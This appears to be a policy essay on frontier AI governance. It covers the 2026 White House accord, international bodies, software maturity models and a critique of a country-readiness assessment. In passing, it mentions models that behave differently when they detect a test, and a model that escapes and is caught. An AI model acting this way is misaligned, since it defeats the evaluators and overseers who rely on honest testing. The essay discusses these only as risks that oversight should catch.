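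Some of the companies' proposals go further than current law. Anthropic wants developers to report stolen model weights within 15 days, whereas the three state laws require an incident report only if the theft leads to death or injury. Anthropic also opposes any federal law that would override the states' laws with standards weaker than those it has proposed.

### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which Trump posted online as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* explains. The company signatories were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, president Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both have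 safety frameworks, did not sign.

The document is two pages long, including a page for signatures, according to Mascellino. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. The companies promise to monitor for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to make sure that models do not break into technical systems "in unintended ways". The internal team, outside auditor and board committee oversee these controls. The companies also agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accept that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

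The White House announced no means of enforcing any of this. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Trump still opposes federal legislation on the subject, and Congress has not agreed on any. *Don't wait for consensus on AI governance*, an opinion article in The Indian Express, points out that the agreement's text does not specify the standards, which gives the companies wide discretion.

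Suppose an outside auditor finds that a company's monitoring would miss a model breaking into another firm's network. The auditor reports this to the board committee, which is supposed to make sure the company fixes it. The quoted passages set no deadline and do not require anyone to tell the government, the public or the other signatories. Illinois, by contrast, will require companies to publish a summary of each yearly audit. The accord does add outside audits for Meta, whose own policy statement does not mention them.

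### The United Nations, Shanghai and the Nordic call

The United Nations has created two non-regulatory bodies for AI, which grew out of the Global Digital Compact its members negotiated in 2024. The United Nations Foundation's *AI Governance* (2026) explains that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is meant to provide evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives governments a regular forum to discuss it.

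The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July 2026. *The Internet Had a North Star* (Komaitis, 2026) describes polite agreement on words such as safety and accountability, but no agreement on what governance should achieve. The early internet, by contrast, had the simple shared aim of letting any network connect to any other. Komaitis found the United States and China reluctant to make collective commitments. American opposition has since become explicit. In September, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any centralised international control of AI, according to *AI global governance needs China to sign on* in The Indian Express.

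China has started its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which is based in Shanghai and began in July 2026 with 29 founding countries. WAICO is open to any country, and its tasks include setting standards and promoting international convergence on AI governance. Because it is an intergovernmental organisation, its members could negotiate formal agreements there. If they adopt standards that differ from the evaluation network's, developers could face two sets of international standards.

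Finland and Norway have tried to gather support for stronger rules with "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". According to the first of the two Indian Express articles, 28 countries have endorsed it. The second counts 20 countries and the EU, and names Germany, South Africa, Canada, Australia, the United Arab Emirates and Singapore among them. The call has three parts:

- Companies would have to test models before deployment and submit to independent evaluation.
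- Countries would use common standards for reporting incidents.
- An international institution would set standards and verify that developers follow them.

These are more demanding than anything in the White House accord, but the United States, China and India have not joined, and the signatories have not explained how they would carry out the plan. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr for middle powers to open their combined market only to developers that accept testing and audits. Leicht's objection that developers could ask Washington for help also applies to this plan.

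In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that decisions about nuclear weapons should not be left to AI. After a summit in 2026 they agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with a dialogue planned for November. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* presents these and other developments as the beginnings of agreement on catastrophic dangers. Its evidence includes risk frameworks in China and the Emirates, laws in Brazil and South Korea, and guidance in the EU and India. These documents differ greatly in legal force, so they are much better evidence of similar concerns than of similar requirements.

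Countries might not need identical rules. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026), at the University of Cambridge, proposes "functional equivalence", under which governments would accept one another's methods if they gave equivalent protection. Officials would need to compare results to judge whether, for example, Japanese purchasing guidance protects people as well as a Korean statute, but the evaluation network has not yet agreed on how to interpret even its own tests.

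In *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, Trager (2026) sees little hope for now of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development. Trager proposes an international body for AI standards, modelled partly on the bodies that govern global finance.

### Convergence through practice

In *Who Governs AI When the World Is Divided*, Hodes asks whether the growing number of summits and declarations is leading to anything durable. Proponents of "convergence through practice" think it can. On this view, a few companies adopt a precaution voluntarily and others copy it. Customers and evaluators then start to expect it, and a legislature can require it without asking companies to do anything unfamiliar.

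Safety frameworks are the best example of convergence. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and California required them of large developers about two years later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most ambitious state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It also identified four measures, including a safety framework, that recur in American and foreign rules.

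Technical guidance could follow the same path. The EU Code requires model evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the network's guidance gives practical advice on achieving both. A developer that ignored the guidance might have to explain to the European AI Office why its own method was as good. Courts provide another route, because American judges in negligence cases often treat an industry's usual precautions as evidence of reasonable care. Plaintiffs might therefore cite the White House accord against a company without an outside auditor. OpenAI already faces a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Duball. Such cases could reach judgment before Congress passes a law.

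But a practice can also stay voluntary for decades. UN experts began discussing rules for state behaviour in cyberspace in 2004 and agreed on eleven voluntary norms in 2015. States reaffirmed the norms in 2021 and later created a permanent forum, but the norms are still not binding. Companies can also abandon a practice before any legislature adopts it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause, which no law required it to keep.

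If legislatures mostly write into law what companies already do, as the CSIS finding suggests, companies have a large influence over the content of the law. Wu (2025) argues that this happens in both the United States and China, where technology companies increasingly regulate AI alongside the authorities and use differences between local governments to advance their interests. Wu attributes the partial convergence between the two countries to this influence. If that is right, similar rules may reflect similar industry pressure as much as agreement about what is safe.

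Critics object that the companies' plans are vague and that the companies have a role in writing the rules. Pielemeier and colleagues find many proposals but few clear rules, and want governments to decide who is responsible and legally liable when a model causes harm. They list Cohere, which published a post on who gets to define the rules for AI, among the competitors that have pushed back. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours limited government, is more sympathetic. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as a step towards self-regulation but thinks some questions remain unanswered.

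Who writes the rules matters most for smaller developers. A yearly audit that costs $5 million takes 0.01% of revenue at a company with $50 billion in revenue, but 2.5% at one with $200 million. California largely spares smaller developers this burden by placing most duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The White House accord has no such limit, and the six companies that signed it will set further standards at their own meetings. They may choose good standards, since they know the technology best, but they have little reason to choose ones that only their smaller rivals already meet.

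Outside groups have not yet produced a common alternative. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compared four open letters published between July and October 2026. One had 1,386 signatures from employees of frontier companies, and another had 84, mostly from academics, technical experts and civil society groups outside the West. The other two came from evaluators and from researchers at two American think tanks. All four letters supported independent oversight and three called for shared standards, but their organisers worked separately and relatively few people signed more than one.

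## How maturity models work and what evidence supports them

Outside reviewers can compare companies' safety frameworks by reading them, but they cannot tell from the text whether a company is organised well enough to carry its framework out. Maturity models are one way to judge this. The record of the Capability Maturity Model (CMM) in software engineering is the best guide to how much a high score is worth.

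### The Capability Maturity Model

In 1986 the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University funded by the US Department of Defense, began work on a way to assess the government's software contractors. *Characterizing the Software Process* (Humphrey, 1987) described an early version, whose five stages Humphrey's team at IBM had already adapted from Philip Crosby's 1979 book on quality management. *Capability Maturity Model for Software, Version 1.1* (Paulk, Curtis and colleagues, 1993) developed it into a full model with 18 "key process areas".

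| Level | How the organisation works | Process areas it must add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initial | Staff improvise, and success depends on individuals | None |
| 2. Repeatable | Managers track cost, schedule and features, and can repeat earlier successes | Six, including project planning, requirements management and quality assurance |
| 3. Defined | Every project adapts one documented standard process | Seven, including training, peer review and coordination between groups |
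| 4. Managed | Staff measure quality and keep it within numerical limits | Two: control of the process and of product quality, both by measurement |
| 5. Optimizing | Staff use the measurements to prevent defects and test improvements | Three: defect prevention, technology change and process change |

To reach a level, an organisation must meet all the goals of every process area at that level and below. A company with excellent peer reviews but no control over its schedules therefore stays at level 1. Paulk and colleagues defend this order by arguing that if managers cannot set realistic schedules, staff will drop good engineering practices when a deadline approaches. They estimated that moving from level 1 to level 2 could take several years, and each later step about two.

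The main benefit of maturity is supposed to be predictability. If ten similar projects are due on 1 May, a level 1 organisation will probably deliver many of them late, on widely varying dates. As it matures, the average delivery date should move closer to 1 May, the dates should vary less, and the organisation should be able to promise earlier delivery. Paulk and colleagues warn that new technologies make results less predictable. They had seen too few organisations at levels 4 and 5 to generalise about them, so they defined those levels partly by analogy with other industries.

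In an appraisal, people at the site fill in a questionnaire, and a trained team uses the answers to decide where to look more closely. The team then interviews staff, reads documents and judges whether the organisation meets the goals of each process area. The team produces a list of strengths and weaknesses and a profile of which areas are satisfied. Two appraisals of the same company can differ because one team may examine a whole division and the next a single product line.

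A "staged" rating requires an organisation to meet everything at one level before it can reach the next. A "continuous" rating gives each process area its own level, so a company might be at level 4 for testing and level 1 for managing suppliers. CMMI, which replaced the CMM in 2002, offers both. In the weblog post *Misinterpreting the CMM*, Logan (2004) preferred the continuous version and thought most organisations had no reason to look beyond level 3, and then only in particular areas. The Software Engineering Institute also had doubts about single ratings. According to Curtis, in *A Mature View of the CMM*, it trained contract evaluators to compare bidders' profiles rather than score their levels.

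### Two maturity models for AI

The CMM assumes that organisations mature in a fixed order. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) rejects this assumption for AI. It points out that in a small company, the founder often supports responsible practices from the start and written policies come later, whereas some large companies' models put written policy first or senior management's support last. The paper's own model sets no order. It follows NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which groups its advice into four pillars: Map (learning about risks), Measure, Manage and Govern.

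The assessor works through about 60 statements under nine topics, each describing something that evidence can confirm, such as whether the company regularly evaluates and documents security problems. Statements that do not yet apply to a system, such as those on monitoring after release, can be left out. For each remaining statement, the assessor gives a low, medium or high rating on three criteria:

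- **Coverage:** how many of NIST's recommended activities the company carries out.
- **Robustness:** whether it does so regularly and systematically, with trained staff and enough resources.
- **Input diversity:** whether it consults a wide range of people inside and outside the company.

A low rating is worth 1 point, a medium 2 and a high 3. A total of 3 points gives a score of 1; 4 or 5 points give a score of 2; 6 or 7 give a 3; 8 give a 4; and 9 give the top score of 5. The assessor can then average the scores by pillar or by subject, such as privacy or security.

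To illustrate the method, Dotan and colleagues scored two companies on measuring risk, using one public document from each. Duolingo's standards for its English test rated high for coverage, medium for robustness and low for input diversity, for a total of 6 points (3 + 2 + 1), which corresponds to a score of 3. OpenAI's April 2023 statement on safety rated low on all three and scored 1.

OpenAI's score partly reflects the choice of document. In December 2023 the company published a draft of its Preparedness Framework. Dotan and colleagues thought the draft suggested very robust plans, but only for catastrophic risk. Their maturity model's statements on measuring risk name subjects such as fairness, privacy and environmental impact. Biological weapons and loss of control would probably come under a general statement about "other impacts", so a frontier developer could neglect both and lose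 few points.

Dotan and colleagues expect scores to vary widely between assessors, and they warn that companies could raise their scores without reducing harm. They deliberately do not score whether a company's measures work. Their next steps were to have groups of people try the model to see what they accepted as evidence, then assess a wide range of companies. Other researchers have since developed separate ways to score countries and frontier developers.

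Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, applied a maturity model on a much larger scale. In February and March 2024 they surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large companies worldwide that developed, sold or used AI. They gave each company two scores out of 100. The organisational maturity score averages answers about matters such as governance, risk assessment and training, each worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points. The operational maturity score is the percentage of relevant safeguards that the company requires for all its relevant AI systems.

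A company needed at least 87.5 points to reach the top level. Nine percent reached it for organisational maturity and 0.8 percent for operational maturity, but no company reached it for both. The average operational score was about 35, and 7 percent of companies scored zero. Reuel and colleagues conclude that companies are better at planning than at carrying out their plans.

That is plausible, but the scoring probably exaggerates the gap. A company still rolling out every safeguard would score zero for operational maturity, while the second-best answer to an organisational question earns 75 points. The operational score also covers only safeguards against risks that the company considers relevant. A company that recognises one risk and fully applies all five safeguards against it scores 100. If it then recognises a second risk with five safeguards and has not yet applied any of them, its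 score falls to 50, even though it now understands its risks better.

The data also come entirely from executives describing their own companies, and Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that some may have given flattering answers. Eighty-eight percent of the organisations thought that the companies that build foundation models, rather than the organisations that use them, should deal with the risks of generative AI. If customers leave those risks to the developer, weaknesses in the developer's processes matter more.

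### Combining several scores

Suppose organisation A scores 4 for testing its models, 4 for filtering dangerous requests, 4 for responding to incidents and 1 for protecting model weights. Its average is (4 + 4 + 4 + 1) ÷ 4 = 3.25, but if its lowest score sets its overall level, it is at level 1. Organisation B scores 3 in all four areas, so it is at level 3 under either rule. A therefore ranks above B if scores are averaged, but below B if the lowest score is used.

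Averages of maturity levels also depend on how the levels are numbered. The CMM's levels are ordinal, so level 4 is higher than level 3 but not by any fixed amount. Renumbering levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 as 1, 5, 6 and 7 would preserve their order but change A's average to 5.5 and B's to 6, which puts B ahead. Ranking by the minimum puts B first under either numbering.

The better rule depends on how the harm could happen. As an invented example, suppose that in any year a dimension at level 4 has a 1 percent chance of failing, one at level 3 a 3 percent chance and one at level 1 a 30 percent chance, and that failures are independent.

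| | Organisation A | Organisation B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Average | 3.25 | 3 |
| Minimum | 1 | 3 |
| Chance of disaster if any one failure is enough | 32% | 11% |
| Chance of disaster if all four must fail | 3 in 10 million | 8 in 10 million |

If one failed safeguard is enough to cause disaster, A's chance of avoiding it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.70, or about 68 percent. Its three good scores cannot make up for the bad one. Weight theft is an example, because the developer's filters no longer apply to the stolen model. If disaster requires every safeguard to fail, A is safer than B, and the average ranks them correctly.

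When a failure on any one of several dimensions could cause a catastrophe, an assessor should use the lowest score among those dimensions as the overall rating. Averaging can hide a weakness. Under Dotan and colleagues' method, a company that scored 5 on nineteen statements in a pillar and 1 on the twentieth would average 4.8. Using the lowest score does mean that one mistaken rating can determine the result, and that a company gets no credit for improving anything except its weakest area. Publishing the separate scores reduces both problems.

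### Whether higher maturity reduced software defects

Most of the statistical evidence comes from a few companies. *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort* (Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter, 2000) analysed 30 software products from one major IT company and found that higher CMM levels went with better quality. Reaching a higher level took extra work, but the company saved more by having fewer mistakes to correct, so development became faster and cheaper overall.

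A later study, *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?* by Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter, examined 7,545 defects in an inventory system of 7.7 million lines of code, which one company had built over twenty years while rising from level 1 to level 5. Defects counted as severe if they crashed the system or made an important function fail. For an average project, a one-level rise was associated with a drop of about 3 percentage points in the share of severe defects among those found during development, and about 14 points among those found after delivery.

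The benefit varied greatly with the kind of project. The table gives their estimates of the percentage of development defects that were severe.

| Type of project | At level 1 | At level 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 68.9% | 44.3% |
| Highly complex | 65.8% | 45.4% |
| Less complex | 61.3% | 60.2% |
| Clear requirements | 64.0% | 46.6% |

Higher maturity made little difference to the severity of development defects when the customer's requirements were ambiguous. For defects found after delivery, it helped about equally whether or not the requirements were clear.

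This study is unusually careful, because outside teams rated the company's maturity, and the developer and the customer checked each other's classification of defects. But the result concerns the share of defects that were severe, so it does not by itself show that there were fewer severe defects. Maturity also mostly rose over time, and the statistical model does not include the calendar year, so better tools or growing familiarity with the system could explain part of the improvement. Harter and colleagues did test for team experience, turnover and size, and none had a significant effect.

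They also describe a less encouraging result from Hewlett-Packard, which tried to cut both defect density and the number of serious defects tenfold in five years by improving its processes. After nine years, defect density had fallen by a factor of six, but serious defects by a factor of only two and a half. An organisation can therefore become much better at preventing ordinary mistakes while making slower progress on serious ones.

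Other studies add less evidence than their number suggests. Harter and Slaughter used twelve years of records from an IT company's systems integration division, the same kind of division that built the inventory system. Agrawal and Chari studied 37 projects at four organisations and found that most factors thought to affect effort, quality and speed mattered less at high maturity. But all 37 were at level 5, leaving no lower-level projects for comparison.

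Selection bias is a problem throughout this research. Companies choose whether to adopt a maturity model, and those that do may already have better managers or more money. Companies whose programmes fail have little reason to publish their data. Curtis admits that many organisations made no lasting gains after an appraisal, and blames poor execution and weak executive support. A controlled experiment would help separate the effect of the model from the effect of good management, but Curtis reports finding few volunteers for the control group. The evidence makes it likely that mature processes reduced serious defects in some large software projects, but it does not give a reliable estimate of their effect in organisations in general.

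### Bach's objection and Curtis's reply

Bach (1994), a process specialist at the software company Borland, argued in *The Immaturity of CMM* that the model "reveres process, but ignores people". He thought that good software depends on skilled people solving unclear problems, which no written procedure can do for them. He pointed out that nobody had written a procedure that lets an ordinary person play chess consistently well, and that software problems are at least as complex.

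Bach's main evidence was the success of companies such as Microsoft and Borland, which would probably have rated at level 1 because they did not manage requirements as formally as level 2 demands. IBM, which had a high rating according to a government auditor Bach spoke to, mishandled a large air traffic control project. Bach also described "level envy", in which companies pursue a higher rating instead of better software.

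Curtis, who had helped write the CMM, replied that a sound process supports talented people by sparing them constant crises and helping them coordinate their work. He argued that Bach's examples suffered from survivorship bias because most of the personal computer software companies of 1983 and 1984 had since disappeared. IBM officials had admitted bypassing many of their standard processes on the air traffic control project to meet an unrealistic schedule.

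That answer defends the process but weakens the case for relying on the rating. A customer who chose IBM for its high maturity rating would still have ended up with a failed project, because the company abandoned its procedures under pressure. Frontier developers also face strong pressure to release models quickly, so an assessor needs to know whether staff followed the safety process the last time doing so could have delayed a release.

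Curtis agreed chasing levels was a real problem. Staff facing a follow-up appraisal want the next rating, so they have a reason to hide problems from the appraisers. Curtis also said the model was not meant for advanced research laboratories or garage start-ups. Frontier developers are established companies with customers, but much of their most dangerous work is advanced research.

Five years later, in a postscript, Bach accepted the CMM as a useful list of issues but still rejected it as a philosophy of good engineering. In *Immaturity of Maturity Models*, Bach (2011) called such models "a dumb idea". The postscript's more moderate position fits the evidence better. Formal process seems to help most on large, complex projects with clear goals, and Bach's examples of successful improvisation came mainly from companies that made their money by innovating.

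### Why frontier AI is harder to study

Harter and colleagues could test the CMM because one company had completed many projects at different maturity levels, and both the developer and the customer could count and classify thousands of defects. Frontier AI offers far fewer cases. METR's comparison covers only twelve companies, and each new model may differ greatly from the last.

Catastrophe, the outcome that matters most, is also too rare to show whether mature developers are safer. Suppose that twelve developers operate for three years without a catastrophe, a total of 36 developer-years. If each had the same constant and independent risk, this record would rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a yearly risk above about 8 percent per developer. If six of the developers were mature and six immature, each group would have only 18 developer-years and the limit for each would rise to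 about 15 percent, so a large difference in safety between the groups could go unnoticed.

Researchers also lack an agreed definition of a defect in a general-purpose AI model. If an inventory program miscounts the stock, the developer and the customer can check the specification and agree that the program is wrong. No specification covers everything a general-purpose model should do or refuse to do. Experience with ambiguous software requirements suggests that a mature process may help less without a full specification. Counting defects is even harder if models behave differently when they detect a test.

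Researchers could get partial evidence from events more common than catastrophes by checking whether developers with higher maturity scores have fewer security breaches, find fewer ways around their filters after release, or discover dangerous behaviour earlier. They would have to allow for how hard each company looks for problems, since a careful developer may record more of them than a careless one. Hewlett-Packard's experience is another reason for caution, because a fall in these common failures would not guarantee an equal fall in the rare ones that could cause a catastrophe.

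## Measuring the readiness of countries

No country has yet faced a catastrophe caused by frontier AI, so nobody can check a country's readiness against results. Assessors instead look at the laws, institutions and past actions a government would rely on. The World Internet Conference published such an assessment for frontier AI in November 2026. Most older country scores measure something else, such as how well a government can use AI.

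### General AI readiness indices

The Government AI Readiness Index, from the consultancy Oxford Insights, covered 195 governments in 2025. According to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), it assesses whether a government can use AI for public benefit, based on government capacity, the technology sector and data infrastructure. The AGILE Index, which Zeng also led, rates 40 countries on 43 indicators drawn from policy documents, governance practices, research output and exposure to risk. A country can use UNESCO's Readiness Assessment Methodology to diagnose its own weaknesses in areas such as law, education and technical capacity, with help from groups outside government. The methodology does not provide a fixed scale for comparing countries.

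A high rank on an index like Oxford's is weak evidence that a country is ready for the risks of frontier AI. A government with excellent public data, a large technology industry, and AI agents in its hospitals and tax offices would probably rank well, even if none of its officials could test whether a model helps people make biological weapons. Its heavy use of AI would also mean that a faulty or hijacked model could do more damage.

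*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), from Stanford University, ranks Luxembourg first when its 2023 figures are adjusted for population, partly because of the country's high rate of AI hiring and inflow of skilled workers. The ranking does not show whether Luxembourg has a regulator that could test a frontier model, though some of those workers might be useful to one.

The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) comes closer to measuring governance. It covers 135 countries and jurisdictions and deducts points from a country's final score for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, so good policies cannot fully make up for a government's own misuse of AI. According to its methodology, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), AI policy counts for 60 percent of the score before this penalty, civil society's work for 10 percent and general enabling conditions for 30 percent. A country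 that scored 40 for policy, 50 for civil society and 90 for conditions would get 24 + 5 + 27 = 56. One with 60, 50 and 40 would get 36 + 5 + 12 = 53 and rank lower despite its better AI policy.

### Who wrote the frontier assessment

The 2026 assessment is part of Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh's report for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It lists Alibaba, Tencent, an international association of mobile phone companies, and CNCERT, China's national emergency response team for computer networks, among its founders (World Internet Conference, 2026). It holds a yearly summit in Wuzhen, in eastern China. China's premier, Li Qiang, spoke at the opening in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit opens with shared vision* (2026).

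Zeng is dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh is a research professor at the University of Cambridge. They jointly lead the conference's AI safety programme, which had released a report on a global framework for AI safety a year earlier, according to China Daily (2025). The group that wrote the 2026 report includes Zeng but not Ó hÉigeartaigh, and all its members came from Chinese universities, the Beijing institute or the conference's staff. The longer list of contributors includes Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax and Tencent, as well as the British Standards Institution and the safety organisation SaferAI.

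Some of these people and organisations have an interest in how China scores. For example, the assessors give a country credit for safety benchmarks published by its institutions, and Zeng's institute publishes one. This does not show that they favoured China. They published the conditions for every rating, which makes errors easier to challenge, but their appendix does not include the evidence behind each country's answers, so a critic would have to search for it again.

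### How the ratings work

The assessors chose 24 countries. Thirteen are high-income, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, France, Germany and Italy. Eight are upper-middle-income, including China and Brazil. Only three, Egypt, Ethiopia and India, are poorer. The assessors used public information on laws and institutions as they stood on 31 August 2026, and on official actions since January 2024. They left out military AI.

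For each country, assessors answered 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether an official channel exists for reporting AI incidents. The answers feed into 22 indicators, which are grouped under six dimensions. The assessors give the country a tier for each indicator: S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They start with the conditions for S and work down until the country meets all the conditions for a tier. They do not add up points, so a country with fewer yes answers can receive a higher tier than one with more.

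A rule or reporting channel counts only if it deals specifically with AI or mentions AI systems. This keeps countries from getting credit for every general law that might apply to AI, but it can leave out useful protections. China's general cybersecurity rules may require the fastest reporting of stolen model weights, yet they would add nothing to its rating unless they mention AI.

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh do not combine the tiers into an overall score for each country, which avoids hiding a serious weakness in an average. They warn readers not to treat the results as a ranking, but they publish a chart of every country's tiers, so anyone can rank the countries by counting them. They also compare the "overall readiness" of richer and poorer countries, which involves combining many indicators.

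### Where countries are strongest and weakest

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh treat a rating in tier S or A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". For each dimension, the table gives the share of ratings in those tiers and the number of countries that reached them on the dimension's strongest and weakest indicators.

| Dimension | Share in S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
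| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16) | Government's own organisation, funding and implementation (7) |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
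| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure (10) | Reporting incidents and near misses (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Risk mitigation and deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Rules for AI agents (8) | Data, supply chains and open-source AI (5) |

The results suggest that governments find it easier to write standards and attend meetings than to control how companies deploy AI. That is plausible, but an A is also much easier to get on some indicators than on others. A country can get an A for standards if it has joined the main international committee on AI standards and, since 2024, adopted one international standard word for word. An A for cross-border enforcement requires a joint investigation or similar cooperation with another country, a ruling on a foreign AI provider, and a way to handle disputes or review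 foreign services. These differences probably explain some of the gap between 51 and 27 percent. Committee membership also helps a country's rating for taking part in international bodies, so it contributes to two of the three strongest results.

The name of the indicator on incidents includes near misses, but a country can reach A, and even S, without any rule that covers them. An A requires an official channel, a legal duty to report and a published record of at least one incident that officials handled. The governments of the six countries in the top two tiers may therefore never learn of a model that escaped and was caught before it did any harm.

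High-income countries did better overall than the other two groups, which had similar results. At a symposium in Beijing on 15 July, six weeks before the cutoff for evidence, Zeng had already said that high-income countries were significantly better prepared, according to Global Times' *Emerging risks, 'backdoor' incident point to necessity of fairer, inclusive AI*. The assessors may have had early results, but an expectation can also affect how hard someone searches for evidence. The finding for poorer countries is especially uncertain because the group has only three countries, so each accounts for a third of its result.

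### Readiness for catastrophic risks

Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh link five of their indicators to catastrophic and existential risks. Of the 24 countries, 11 reached tier S or A for safety research, about nine for adversarial testing, five for deployment controls, ten for independent verification, and seven for cross-border warnings and exercises. The counts for testing and verification are calculated from percentages in the report. In total, about 42 of the 120 ratings on these indicators were S or A, an average readiness of 35 percent. The average across all 22 indicators is about 39 percent.

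If a country needs all five capabilities to be ready for a catastrophe, at most five of the 24 countries qualify, and possibly none, because only five have strong enough deployment controls. The 35 percent figure is not the share of countries that are ready.

A top rating on these indicators may have little to do with catastrophic risk. A country can reach A for deployment controls if it requires companies to file high-risk AI systems with the state, has a procedure for suspending them, and has restricted at least one product since 2024. A data-protection authority's ban on a chatbot for mishandling personal data would meet the last condition. Such a ban shows that officials can stop a product, which would matter in an emergency, but not that they could recognise a model that helps people make weapons. A joint exercise counts if it includes any AI scenario, so one about deepfake fraud could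 help a country's rating on an indicator linked to catastrophe.

Yes-or-no questions also hide differences in scale. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, reports that the main American agency for testing AI has a yearly budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for the British AI Security Institute. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. Both countries would answer yes if asked whether they have dedicated funding.

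The assessors also treat joint action by several ministries as evidence of coordination. In China, seven national authorities jointly issued the 2023 measures on generative AI. Delo's article describes Chinese oversight as scattered across many agencies, some of which lack technical skill. It adds that many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to companies' models. Ministries can agree on a text and still be slow to decide who should inspect a dangerous model, so joint rules are weak evidence that they would work well together in a crisis.

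### Working through the indicator on laws

The first indicator, on laws, policies and ethical rules, shows how much the tier conditions matter. Six of its ten questions are about rules, two are about a national strategy and an ethics code, and two are about official action on a specific AI product.

- **S** requires a general AI law, duties for general-purpose or generative models, rules on synthetic content, a national strategy, an ethics code, and a penalty, ban or other decision on a specific product.
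- **A** requires a "yes" to at least one of the six questions about rules, and either a decision, an investigation or a regulatory meeting about a specific product.
- **B** requires only a "yes" to one of the six questions about rules.
- **C** requires a national strategy and an ethics code.

Countries that meet none of these sets of conditions get D. Four invented countries would receive these ratings:

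| Country | Rules and policies | Action on AI products | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corland | Comprehensive binding law, with model duties and synthetic content rules; strategy and ethics code | None | B |
| Dovia | One provincial rule | One investigation opened | A |
| Estmark | A bill before parliament; no AI rules in force | One regulatory meeting | A |
| Fennia | Strategy and ethics code; no AI rules or bill | Ten fines under privacy law | C |

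Dovia receives a higher tier than Corland, even though Corland has five yeses and Dovia has two. If Corland issued a single fine, it would move from B to S.

It is reasonable to value action over text, because a government can pass a strict law and never enforce it, and companies may then ignore it. An investigation shows that at least one official has the power and the will to question a company. On this view, Dovia has shown that it has such an official, while Corland has not.

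But a country may have imposed no penalties because its law is new or because companies are obeying it. South Korea's AI act took effect only in January 2026, seven months before the assessors' cutoff. That record is too short to show whether a government is neglecting its law.

The conditions also do not consistently give higher tiers to countries that act. Fennia has done the most to punish companies, yet it gets the lowest tier because it has no AI-specific rule. Dovia's investigation might be unrelated to its provincial rule. For example, the rule could cover hiring software while the investigation concerns a chatbot's use of personal data. In that case, Dovia's A would not show that its AI rule works.

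The preference for action is sound, but the assessors apply it badly. Their main mistake is treating the six kinds of rule as interchangeable, so a bill that may never pass counts as much towards A as a comprehensive law. Rating rules and enforcement separately would solve most of the problem. Corland would then score high for its rules and have no enforcement record, while Dovia would have a weak rule and a little enforcement.

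### Missing evidence, EU law and company documents

Assessors record a "no" when they find no evidence of an arrangement in the sources they search, though Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that it may still exist. A government that keeps its emergency plan secret therefore gets the same answer as one with no plan. Countries that publish little, or whose official websites are hard to reach, are likely to look less prepared than they are.

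The assessors also count EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy. This is partly fair because the EU AI Act binds companies in these countries as firmly as a national law would. However, a single change to EU law could affect three of the 24 countries and move a result by 12.5 percentage points. The European AI Office also supervises the most capable models, so part of the readiness credited to these countries depends on an EU office. For a background score in their study of middle powers, Schwab and colleagues avoided double counting by crediting each member state for either its own AI law or the EU's, whichever scored higher.

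State and provincial rules can count too. California's SB 53 could therefore help the rating of the United States, although no federal law requires developers to report AI incidents. Counting the California law may be reasonable, since several leading developers have their headquarters there. A similar rule in a province without any AI developers would do much less, but it would count equally under the tier conditions on laws.

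A country can reach an A for adversarial testing if it has published results from attempts to break a specific model's safeguards, along with published tests of a whole AI system or agent. Both can come from companies or universities, so one developer that publishes detailed safety reports could earn its country an A even if no government official can repeat the tests.

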